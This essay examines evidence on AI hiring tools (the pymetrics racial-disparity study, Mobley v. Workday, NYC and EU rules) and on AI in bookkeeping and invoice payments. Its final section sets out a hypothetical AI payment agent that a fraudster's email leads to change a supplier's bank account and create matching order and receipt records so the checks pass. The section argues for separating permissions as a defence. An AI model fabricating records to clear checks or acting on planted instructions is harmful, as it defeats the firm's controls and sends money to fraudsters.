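In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, scored all the applications. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily. Its agreement with the researchers let it remove confidential information before publication, but not block or change the findings.

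Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its own database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications did not score above 0.5.

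A high score therefore means someone plays the games much as the chosen employees do. It is weak evidence of how well that person would work, unless the employer picked its best performers as the examples.

The records contain recommendations but no final decisions, so Bommasani and colleagues assume, reasonably, that applicants without a recommendation were rejected. The average position drew 2,404 applications, of which about 1,400 would have come with a recommendation. A recruiter with 1,400 recommended applicants has little reason to look at the other 1,000. If recruiters did ignore those applicants, the employers had delegated the rejections to pymetrics.

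### The four-fifths test

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, has a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. It divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant.

Suppose software recommends 60 of 100 white applicants for a job and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. If the software treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so the job shows adverse impact. With 40 applicants in each group and the same two rates, chance would produce such a gap about 18% of the time, so the job would not count as showing adverse impact.

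Developers often treat this rule as a measure of whether a tool complies with the law, as Raghavan and Kim noted in a 2024 law article on the rule's limitations. Pymetrics also used the rule this way and tried to remove bias from each model. Outside researchers funded by Pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that training constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. But a model can meet the rule on its vendor's test data and still fail to meet it on later applicants.

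### Why results need reading position by position

Pymetrics comfortably passes the impact-ratio test when results are pooled across all positions. Its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as the US guidelines do.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
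| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 47 of 883 | 82 of 772 | 6 of 748 | 4 of 877 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.74% | 25.87% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top group's rate there | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. These counts include a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%. Without it, 136 positions rather than 82 would show adverse impact against Black applicants.

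Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's researchers, explains the pooled result with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. On average, the two patterns cancel out. The example clearly illustrates the danger of pooling, but such cancelling can't be the main explanation here. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants, many should show adverse impact against white applicants, and only four do.

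Dilution fits the numbers better. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white applicants apply for each of four jobs. The software recommends 60% of both groups for three of the jobs, but 60% of white applicants and 31% of Black applicants for the fourth. The pooled rates are 60% for white applicants and about 53% for Black applicants, so the ratio is 0.88 and the software passes, although the ratio for the fourth job is 0.52.

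The real figures are similar. At the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, their recommendation rate was about 29 percentage points below the top group's (a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations across 39,986 applications). Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, that shortfall is about 7.5 points, close to the pooled gap of 5.8, but fair results at other positions do not help people who applied to these 82.

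Even grouping similar jobs hides most of the problem. The combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants were below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. Computer and mathematical jobs as a group were above 0.8, although 16.7% of the individual positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. In sales, the share was 3.1%.

### How many applicants this affected

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, and it covers 39,986 applications. The Stanford HAI summary presents it as a share of people, stating that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to such positions. The actual shares of people are higher, at 30.70% and 18.53%, because some people applied more than once.

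The software also didn't turn down all of those applications. At the top group's rate, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants (about 7.5% of that group's total) and 29,320 from Asian applicants (about 3.8%). The records don't show how well anyone would have done the job, so nobody can say how many of these additional applications were wrongly rejected.

About 60% of applicants didn't state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the affected people and positions, which seems right for the totals. The percentages could be too high or too low, since people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Many of the positions may also have been outside the US. Over half of the applicants gave no country, and the city they named most often was London. The four-fifths test can still describe a gap in a London office, but US law may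 not apply there.

When the researchers compared groups by both race and gender, the shares rose. About 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of the rise comes from comparing more groups, because the highest rate among eight groups tends to be higher than the highest among four.

About a quarter of the positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, roughly 19 of the 82, received 80% of the affected applications. A vendor that tested each position could fix most of the problem by correcting a small number of models.

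The study can't show why the gaps arose. In the interview by Smith, co-author Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures how much risk players will take by having them pump up balloons, and Bana points out that risk looks different to someone living at the poverty line. The models are also trained on data from a firm's current staff, who may not be very diverse. An employer could test this second explanation by retraining a model on a more varied group of good employees and checking whether the gap narrows.

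### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people miss out at one employer after another, as the theory of correlated errors predicts. Of those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of not leading to a recommendation, only about 1 person in 6,000 would miss out on all ten (0.418^10). This benchmark is rough because rejection rates vary widely between positions. The researchers calculated a better one from the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, assuming the outcomes were independent. The observed rate was above this benchmark for every number of applications they studied.

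The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants made exactly ten applications. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people. About 10% of them got no recommendation, compared with 3% under the simple calculation. In these data, 84% of applicants applied only once.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics kept game results for 330 days and reused them. Someone who played badly because of a headache would have that result used in every application for most of a year. Some employers shared a model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. The excess mostly comes from different models responding to the same game results in similar ways.

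Real differences between applicants could also explain some of the repeated rejections. If certain people are poorly suited to most of these jobs, ten accurate employers would all reject them more often than chance predicts, even without a common vendor. To see what happens without a common vendor, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched the benchmark. Among fictitious applicants with three applications, for example, 41.6% got no response from any company, compared with a benchmark of 43.8%.

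This comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists wrote the applications to be about equally appealing, so the fictitious applicants didn't vary in ability as real people do. The economists' results can't show how often separate employers would reject the same real person. Repeated rejection is clearly more common in the pymetrics data than expected by chance, but how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor is unknown.

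A simulation suggests that few people, if any, were shut out completely. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of past applicants, and got results for 939 people. Each would have received at least 52 recommendations, or about 11%. But someone with the lowest total who applied to ten positions at random would have about a one in three chance of receiving none.

People don't apply at random, so the researchers also limited each person to models that had scored applicants with overlapping job searches. With this limit, it took 25 applications per person for the share of people with no recommendation to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. A recommendation only adds an applicant to the group whose applications a recruiter may read.

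### The vendor's response, and newer tools

Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, didn't respond to a request for comment, according to the Fortune article *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In its own earlier analysis, pymetrics pooled its results and found no gap that would attract legal scrutiny.

Harver's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (July 2025) reports that the auditor BABL AI found the pymetrics assessments fair under New York City's rules for hiring software. The audit came before the study by Bommasani and colleagues, so it was not a response to their findings. They point out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and employers, which could hide the gaps they found.

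These percentages don't describe today's LLM tools, because the data end in December 2022, before language-model screening became common, and the models scored games rather than résumés. An LLM that screens résumés can detect names, schools and clubs, which the games left out. It also doesn't need training data from an employer's current staff. The racial gaps in its results could be larger or smaller, and an employer would have to measure them for each job.

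### Managers who overrule a test

An older set of records suggests that letting managers freely overrule a score often leads to worse hires. An employer might want to allow this because a score can be unfair. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had begun to use an online test of skills and personality. An algorithm rated each new applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers compared with their later performance. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

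The records cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after locations began using the test. Locations adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare hires with and without the test while allowing for differences between places and months. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. Longer stays matter to firms where half of those who leave do so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

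Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers went against the test by counting exceptions. They counted one exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and left the better-rated one unhired. They divided each manager's total by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies.

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for four jobs. A manager who hires three greens and one yellow has passed over two greens for the yellow, which counts as two exceptions. The worst possible choice, both reds and two yellows, would have produced 22 exceptions. The exception rate is therefore 2 ÷ 22, or 9%. A manager who hires two greens, one yellow and one red makes eight exceptions, a rate of 36%.

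The average exception rate was 22%. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for applicants' ratings. If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it lacked, their exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken judgement. This fits laboratory evidence that professionals often reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

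The records don't include job offers, so a manager who followed the test can appear to have overruled it. This happens if every green applicant turns a job down and the manager then hires a yellow one. An unpleasant workplace could cause both more refusals and shorter stays. The researchers reduce this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but a manager whom applicants dislike could still have the same effect.

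Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire. The firms recorded output per hour for about a quarter of hires. In this group, red-rated workers did slightly better than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The test seems to have predicted how long people would stay but not how fast they would work. Still, managers who made many exceptions weren't giving up longer stays for faster work, because their hires were no more productive.

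These results don't justify banning exceptions. Managers' hunches can make hiring worse on average even when the score is unfair to one group, and an employer that enforced a score like those from pymetrics would also enforce its racial gaps. A sensible employer would first check the score for each position. It could then limit how many exceptions each manager makes and record how those hires turn out.

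### Bookkeeping with AI

Accountants who use AI appear to get more done, but the main study of their work doesn't show whether their books contain fewer mistakes. Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. A company that sells AI-based accounting software supplied the transaction records.

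They report that accountants who used AI provided 55% more client support per week. These accountants moved about 8.5% of their time, about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from routine data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers became 12% more detailed.

Choi and Xie treat the extra detail and the faster closing as signs of better financial reporting. Both are useful to a business, but neither measures how often entries are wrong. A ledger that files the pump invoice under "pump repairs, north plant" is more detailed than one that files it under "repairs", but both are wrong if the pumps are a capital cost. A firm can also close its books faster by checking less. To measure accuracy, someone would have to recheck a sample of entries without knowing whether a person or the software had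 chosen the category.

The firms also chose whether to use AI, and well-run firms may adopt new software early and close their books quickly anyway. Choi and Xie acknowledge this in the registration for a follow-up experiment, in which about 300 accountants would do tasks such as categorising transactions with or without AI. The survey has a similar weakness, because nine of the 277 accountants worked for the partner company and almost all the others used its software, according to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). It would therefore largely miss people who dislike such software or gave it up after a bad experience.

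Senior accountants tend to step in when the software's confidence drops, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works. Junior staff are more likely to accept its output, even when the software marks it as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by the trade news site CFO Dive, add that less experienced accountants may also make too little use of good suggestions. Less experienced accountants therefore seem to be worse at telling when to trust the software.

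This could matter a great deal to a firm that uses confidence scores to decide which entries to review. Suppose the software marks 100 entries as uncertain, and 30 of them are wrong. A senior accountant who checks them all and corrects 90% of the errors leaves 3. A junior who accepts 80 of the entries unread and corrects 90% of the errors in the other 20 leaves about 25. In either case, the firm could truthfully say that it sends every uncertain entry to a person for review. It could send those entries to senior staff instead, but they still wouldn't see mistakes the software made with high confidence, such as the misread footer date in the OCBC tests.

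Firms may find it harder to replace those senior staff. Some recruiters feared losing skills to AI, and junior accountants may never develop theirs. In its summary of the research, MIT Sloan asks how organisations should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI, but the study didn't follow anyone through a career.

### What companies report about payments

Most published figures on invoices come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The consulting firm Deloitte describes a client that processes 92% of its invoices without human handling, but gives no error rate. At a firm with 100,000 invoices a year, that would be 92,000 invoices. With the same 92% rate, the firm would make 92 mistakes a year if 0.1% of those invoices were wrong, and 1,840 if 2% were.

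A high rate can be a bad sign. A firm can raise it by improving its purchase orders so that more invoices match, or by loosening the matching rules so that more bad invoices pass. To show which happened, Deloitte's client would need to recheck a random sample of the 92% and publish how many of those invoices it should have stopped.

In November 2026 Trustmi, which sells payment-security software, reported that errors affect 1 dollar in 48, or about 2.1%. For a company that pays its suppliers $100 million a year, that is about $2.1 million. Trustmi profits when companies worry about payment errors, so the figure may be an overestimate.

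Affected dollars also aren't necessarily lost dollars. If an $11,400 invoice overcharges by $1,900, a company could count either amount as affected. A ratio of dollars doesn't show how many invoices are wrong, since one faulty invoice for $100,000 counts as much as a hundred faulty invoices for $1,000 each. Without a comparison between payments that people approved and payments that software approved, the figure isn't evidence for or against AI.

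The two figures come from different companies and measure different things, so they don't show that Deloitte's client misdirects 2% of its touchless payments. The records lack a single firm's figures for how many payments its software approved alone, how many of those were wrong, how much money it lost and how much it recovered. A firm would already have most of this information in its ledger and bank records, and a random recheck would supply much of the rest.

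### How errors come to light

Hiring and invoice processing differ most in what happens after a mistake.

| Error | Who bears most of the loss | Who can notice it | Can the firm reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicant rejected | The applicant | Usually nobody, from a single case | Rarely, once someone else has the job |
| Unsuitable applicant advanced | The employer | Interviewers, or later the person's manager | Easily before an offer, at some cost afterwards |
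| Valid invoice held or refused | The supplier, and the firm if it owes late fees | The supplier | Yes, by paying late |
| Faulty invoice paid | The firm | An auditor, a clerk or an honest supplier | Often with a known supplier, seldom with a fraudster |

Suppliers complain when invoices go unpaid, so firms learn of these errors without having to look for them, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. Each of the roughly 3,600 people who made four applications through pymetrics and got no recommendation would have seen, at most, four separate rejections. Each employer could see only its own decisions. Only the vendor had the records that connected them, and the pattern became known because the vendor agreed to share those records.

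A firm can also look for faulty payments at any time, for example by comparing its ledger with suppliers' statements, but an employer has no such record for checking whether it was right to reject an applicant.

Correcting the record also doesn't undo the harm. Pymetrics could rescore old applicants with every model it could still run, as the simulation did, but an applicant whose score improved still couldn't have a job that someone else filled two years ago. The most similar invoice error is a payment to a fraudster's account, because correcting the record doesn't recover the money.

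A firm that makes a mistake in processing an invoice bears the loss, so it has a reason to look for further mistakes. An employer has much less reason to search its records for suitable applicants it rejected, unless a regulator or court requires it to.

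## Lawsuits, audits and legal duties of human review

A lawsuit can force companies to disclose who or what rejected an applicant, which surveys and experiments can't do. But in *Mobley v. Workday*, the most closely watched US case, no court has yet decided whether the software screened people out or discriminated against them. The US rules on AI hiring described below don't require a person to review applications, while EU law does in some cases. Listed companies must by law control their payments, but they can choose whether a person or a program checks the invoices.

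### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday on 21 February 2023. Many employers use the company's software to collect and sort applications. Mobley had complained in June 2021 to the EEOC, which dismissed the charge in November 2022, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

The court dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it. The amended complaint alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One was a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

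Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because Mobley had alleged no facts to support it. She kept the claim of disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent.

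Workday argued that it only sells software, so laws that bind employers don't apply to it. Lin answered that those laws also cover an employer's agents. A vendor can become an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

She contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort people by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ICO similarly distinguishes software that applies a fixed rule from software that evaluates someone.

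At that stage, a judge has to assume the complaint's factual allegations are true. Lin found that the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that an algorithm was responsible. The 1:50 a.m. email is fairly good evidence that nobody read the application, but it is weak evidence of AI, because a disqualifying question written by the employer could also trigger a rejection in the middle of the night. That kind of screening would be much closer to the spreadsheet.

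### Who counts as denied a recommendation

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can choose to join one lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a low bar. The step's only direct effect is that possible members get a notice inviting them to join.

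The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), that phrase has three parts:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result wasn't a recommendation to hire.
3. The employer received that result, or Workday's software rejected the applicant automatically.

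Workday replied that nobody fits this description, because it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants. But its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and can rate the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that software can take part in a decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself, so an applicant rated "low" could fit the description.

She left open whether a "good" or "fair" rating also counts as a denial. If it does, the collective could include someone whose application a recruiter read carefully and rejected for other reasons. Membership would therefore show that AI had rated an applicant, but not that the rating had decided the outcome.

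Members also don't have to prove that they were qualified. When they seek an order to stop the practice, the harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so the court doesn't need to know how each rejected applicant would have done in the job. Employers lack that information, which keeps them from measuring their wrong rejections. The court may need it if applicants seek money, since their qualifications could then affect what they can claim.

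### The 2026 rulings and Workday's reply

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also held that Workday can be directly liable under that law for what it does on its customers' behalf, whether or not the customers themselves are liable.

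Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a disability claim related to asthma and surviving cancer, HR Dive reported. The plaintiff alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff only because the plaintiffs hadn't obtained permission to add them. These rulings don't decide whether the allegations are true.

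The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to turn the case into a class action, which can cover everyone who fits a definition without each person having to join. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce past bias, which Workday disputes. They also cite a Workday witness who said applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340 Dayton, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting.

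Workday responded with two filings on 10 November, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that each customer switches on and configures the three disputed features. Two different companies built those features, using different training data. Workday also argues that, for most members of the collective, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

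Workday and the plaintiffs could both be partly right. Suppose an employer switches on Candidate Skills Match and its recruiters reject applications rated "low" without opening them. The employer chose the feature and a recruiter clicked "reject", as Workday says, but the rating decided the outcome, as the plaintiffs say.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This supports its point that many members may never have been scored. It's much weaker evidence that the features do no harm, since most applications fail anyway and people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them. If a feature halved older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 5%, their rejection rate would rise only from 90% to 95%, so nearly all of them would report a rejection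 with or without the feature.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The hearing is about whether applicants can sue as a group, not whether Workday discriminated.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The court would need to know who effectively decided, and whether the software put older applicants at a disadvantage. Records could answer the question of who decided if they showed, for each application:

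- whether the employer had a disputed feature switched on for that job, and what result it gave;
- whether a disqualifying question or another rule set by the employer caused the rejection;
- whether anyone opened the application before rejecting it, and for how long.

Suppose hiring software rates 1,000 applicants "low". If recruiters open 20 of those applications and reject all 1,000, the employer has delegated at least 980 rejections to the software. If they open 900 and interview 150 applicants, the recruiters probably make most of the decisions themselves. The rating could still influence them, since reviewers in experiments often followed biased advice.

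Evidence of an age gap is harder to get. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested using graduation years or work experience as a substitute for age. A researcher could use these to compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Comparing them job by job could reveal gaps that pooled figures hide, as they hid racial gaps in the pymetrics records.

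To test causation, the researcher could compare results at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on, or rerun the software on the same résumés with later graduation years. If the scores rose, the software was responding to a clue about age. If they didn't, it might still be responding to something else, such as a long career.

Workday's own tests for bias might help, but the company doesn't have to hand them over because a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, Law360 reported.

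Workday could lose even if it showed that employers made every final decision, because Lin's test is only whether its software took part. It could also win if older applicants did no worse because of the software, even if the software decided nearly every rejection.

### New York's audit

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants when software assesses them. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must also get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day.

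The New York State Comptroller examined two years of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

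The staff also phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. That isn't reassuring, because the department relies mainly on complaints and most test calls were misrouted. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had identified.

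The 17 problems can't be used to estimate how common problems are among the city's employers, because the sample leaves out employers that should have published an audit and didn't. Researchers and campaigners had identified the 32 companies by their published audits, so all of them had at least tried to comply.

### How a firm can decide that the law doesn't apply

New York City's audit rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by concluding that its use of the software meets none of these conditions.

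Suppose an employer ranks applicants with an AI score that counts for 40%, experience for 35% and education for 25%. The score carries the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 34%, 35% and 31%, it can argue that the law no longer applies, although many of the same people would probably end up at the top.

Many employers don't use explicit weights. A manager may call an AI score one factor among several while rejecting nearly everyone who scores badly, like the manager in the ICO's case study who barely looked at candidates rated red. The firm could still sincerely conclude that people make its decisions, as some employers in the ICO's report apparently did.

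A firm that concludes it isn't covered won't publish an audit or notify applicants. Applicants then don't know there is anything to complain about, and the city, which waits for complaints, has no reason to check. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the system often relies on employers to identify themselves as covered.

Illinois law avoids much of this problem. Since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring if the effect is discriminatory, and it doesn't exempt software that plays a minor part. The law also requires notice, but the state has postponed the detailed rules.

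### What the law asks of the reviewer

Connecticut's SB 5 covers more software than New York's law, but it requires notice rather than human review. According to Cunningham and Witt, the Connecticut law applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. The employer must then tell applicants what the tool is for, what data it uses and how it assesses them. Legislators dropped provisions that would have required employers to explain the main reasons for a rejection and tell people about a right to opt out of data processing.

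SB 5 also bars employers from using the software as a defence to a discrimination claim, although courts may consider evidence that the employer tested it for bias. Cunningham and Witt say the framework for hiring tools takes effect on 1 October 2027. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, says the bar on the AI defence takes effect on 1 October 2026.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, authorised by other laws or necessary for a contract. Guidelines from European data protection authorities suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might use the contract exception to sift out irrelevant ones automatically. Under the consent and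 contract exceptions, applicants can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

Adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. The guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome, which is close to effective control. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's top court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose scores employers routinely follow. But the right to ask for human review helps only people who know that software rejected them.

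The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk hiring software whether or not an applicant asks for it. Software that filters applications or evaluates candidates is classed as high-risk, with some exceptions for minor tasks. Vendors must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, although warnings did little to help reviewers in the hiring experiments.

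The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, which for hiring systems would end no later than 2 December 2027. The duties already apply unless a postponement is in force, so employers should check the Act's current text.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US discrimination law, as Lin reads it | An employer or its agent, including software that takes part in the decision, causes an unlawful disparity | No set role for a person |
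| New York's Local Law 144 | Software replaces or outweighs other judgement | Yearly bias audit, published summary and notice |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Software is a substantial factor | Notice |
| GDPR Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | A legal exception and, in most cases, a person who steps in on request |
| EU AI Act | Software filters or evaluates applicants | A trained person with authority to override it |

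New York's law and Article 22 apply only to decisions that software dominates, so a firm can avoid them by giving a person a larger role, or by claiming to. The AI Act mostly removes that incentive, because a hiring system can count as high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision.

### Internal controls on payments

Invoice approval isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and Article 22 of the GDPR protects people rather than companies. For US-listed companies, the main duties come from rules on financial reporting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

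These controls must provide reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. US securities law allows that authorisation to be "general or specific". A manager who approves the pump invoice gives specific authorisation, while a policy of paying every invoice under $20,000 that passes a three-way match gives general authorisation. A company can therefore lawfully pay the $11,400 invoice without anyone looking at it, as long as the match works.

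A company can have a "material weakness" in its controls before it loses any money. The term means there is a reasonable possibility that a control will let through an error large enough to matter to investors. At a large company, one wrong payment of $11,400 won't matter to them, but a flaw that affects every supplier payment might. A hiring lawsuit, by contrast, usually starts with people who say they have already been harmed.

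AI can make these controls harder to test. US auditing standards let an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if nobody has changed the program and the company has good controls over program changes. This works for a three-way match with fixed rules but less well for an LLM, because the model may treat the same invoice differently on different runs and its vendor may update it.

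### One agent with three permissions

Separation of duties is one of the oldest controls on payments, and a company can undo it by giving one AI agent access to email, purchasing records and payments. Suppose a fraudster poses as the pump supplier:

1. The fraudster emails a notice of a new bank account and an invoice for $11,400.
2. The agent believes the email and changes the account in the supplier's record.
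3. It compares the invoice with the record. The account numbers match, because the agent has just changed one of them.
4. It finds no purchase order or goods receipt for this invoice, so it creates both from the details on the invoice to clear the exception.
5. The three-way match passes, and the agent releases the payment.

Every check in the log passed, but the invoice, the order and the receipt all came from the fraudster. A three-way match protects the company only if these documents come from different sources. The agent read them correctly, so better extraction wouldn't have helped.

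Suppose one employee updates supplier records, another releases payments, and each misses 10% of fake account changes. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the fakes get through. An agent that does both jobs may also miss 10% at the first step, but it has no independent check on its own record at the second, so 10% of the fakes could get through.

Splitting the work among three agents helps only partly. If they run on the same model and read the same email, they may all accept the same false statement. Limiting their permissions is more dependable. For example, the agent could read emails and propose a new account number, but not save the change, create a receipt or release money. The payment system would refuse any changed account until a person had phoned the supplier on the number already on file.

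A manager's approval at the end isn't a good substitute, because formal control isn't effective without the information needed to exercise it. A manager who sees only a list of 200 payments marked "all checks passed" can't tell the fraudulent payment from the other 199.

Even without payment permissions, an employee who can edit the agent's instructions could tell it to add a supplier, approve an invoice and pay it. Auditors should therefore check who can change the agent's instructions as well as who can release money.
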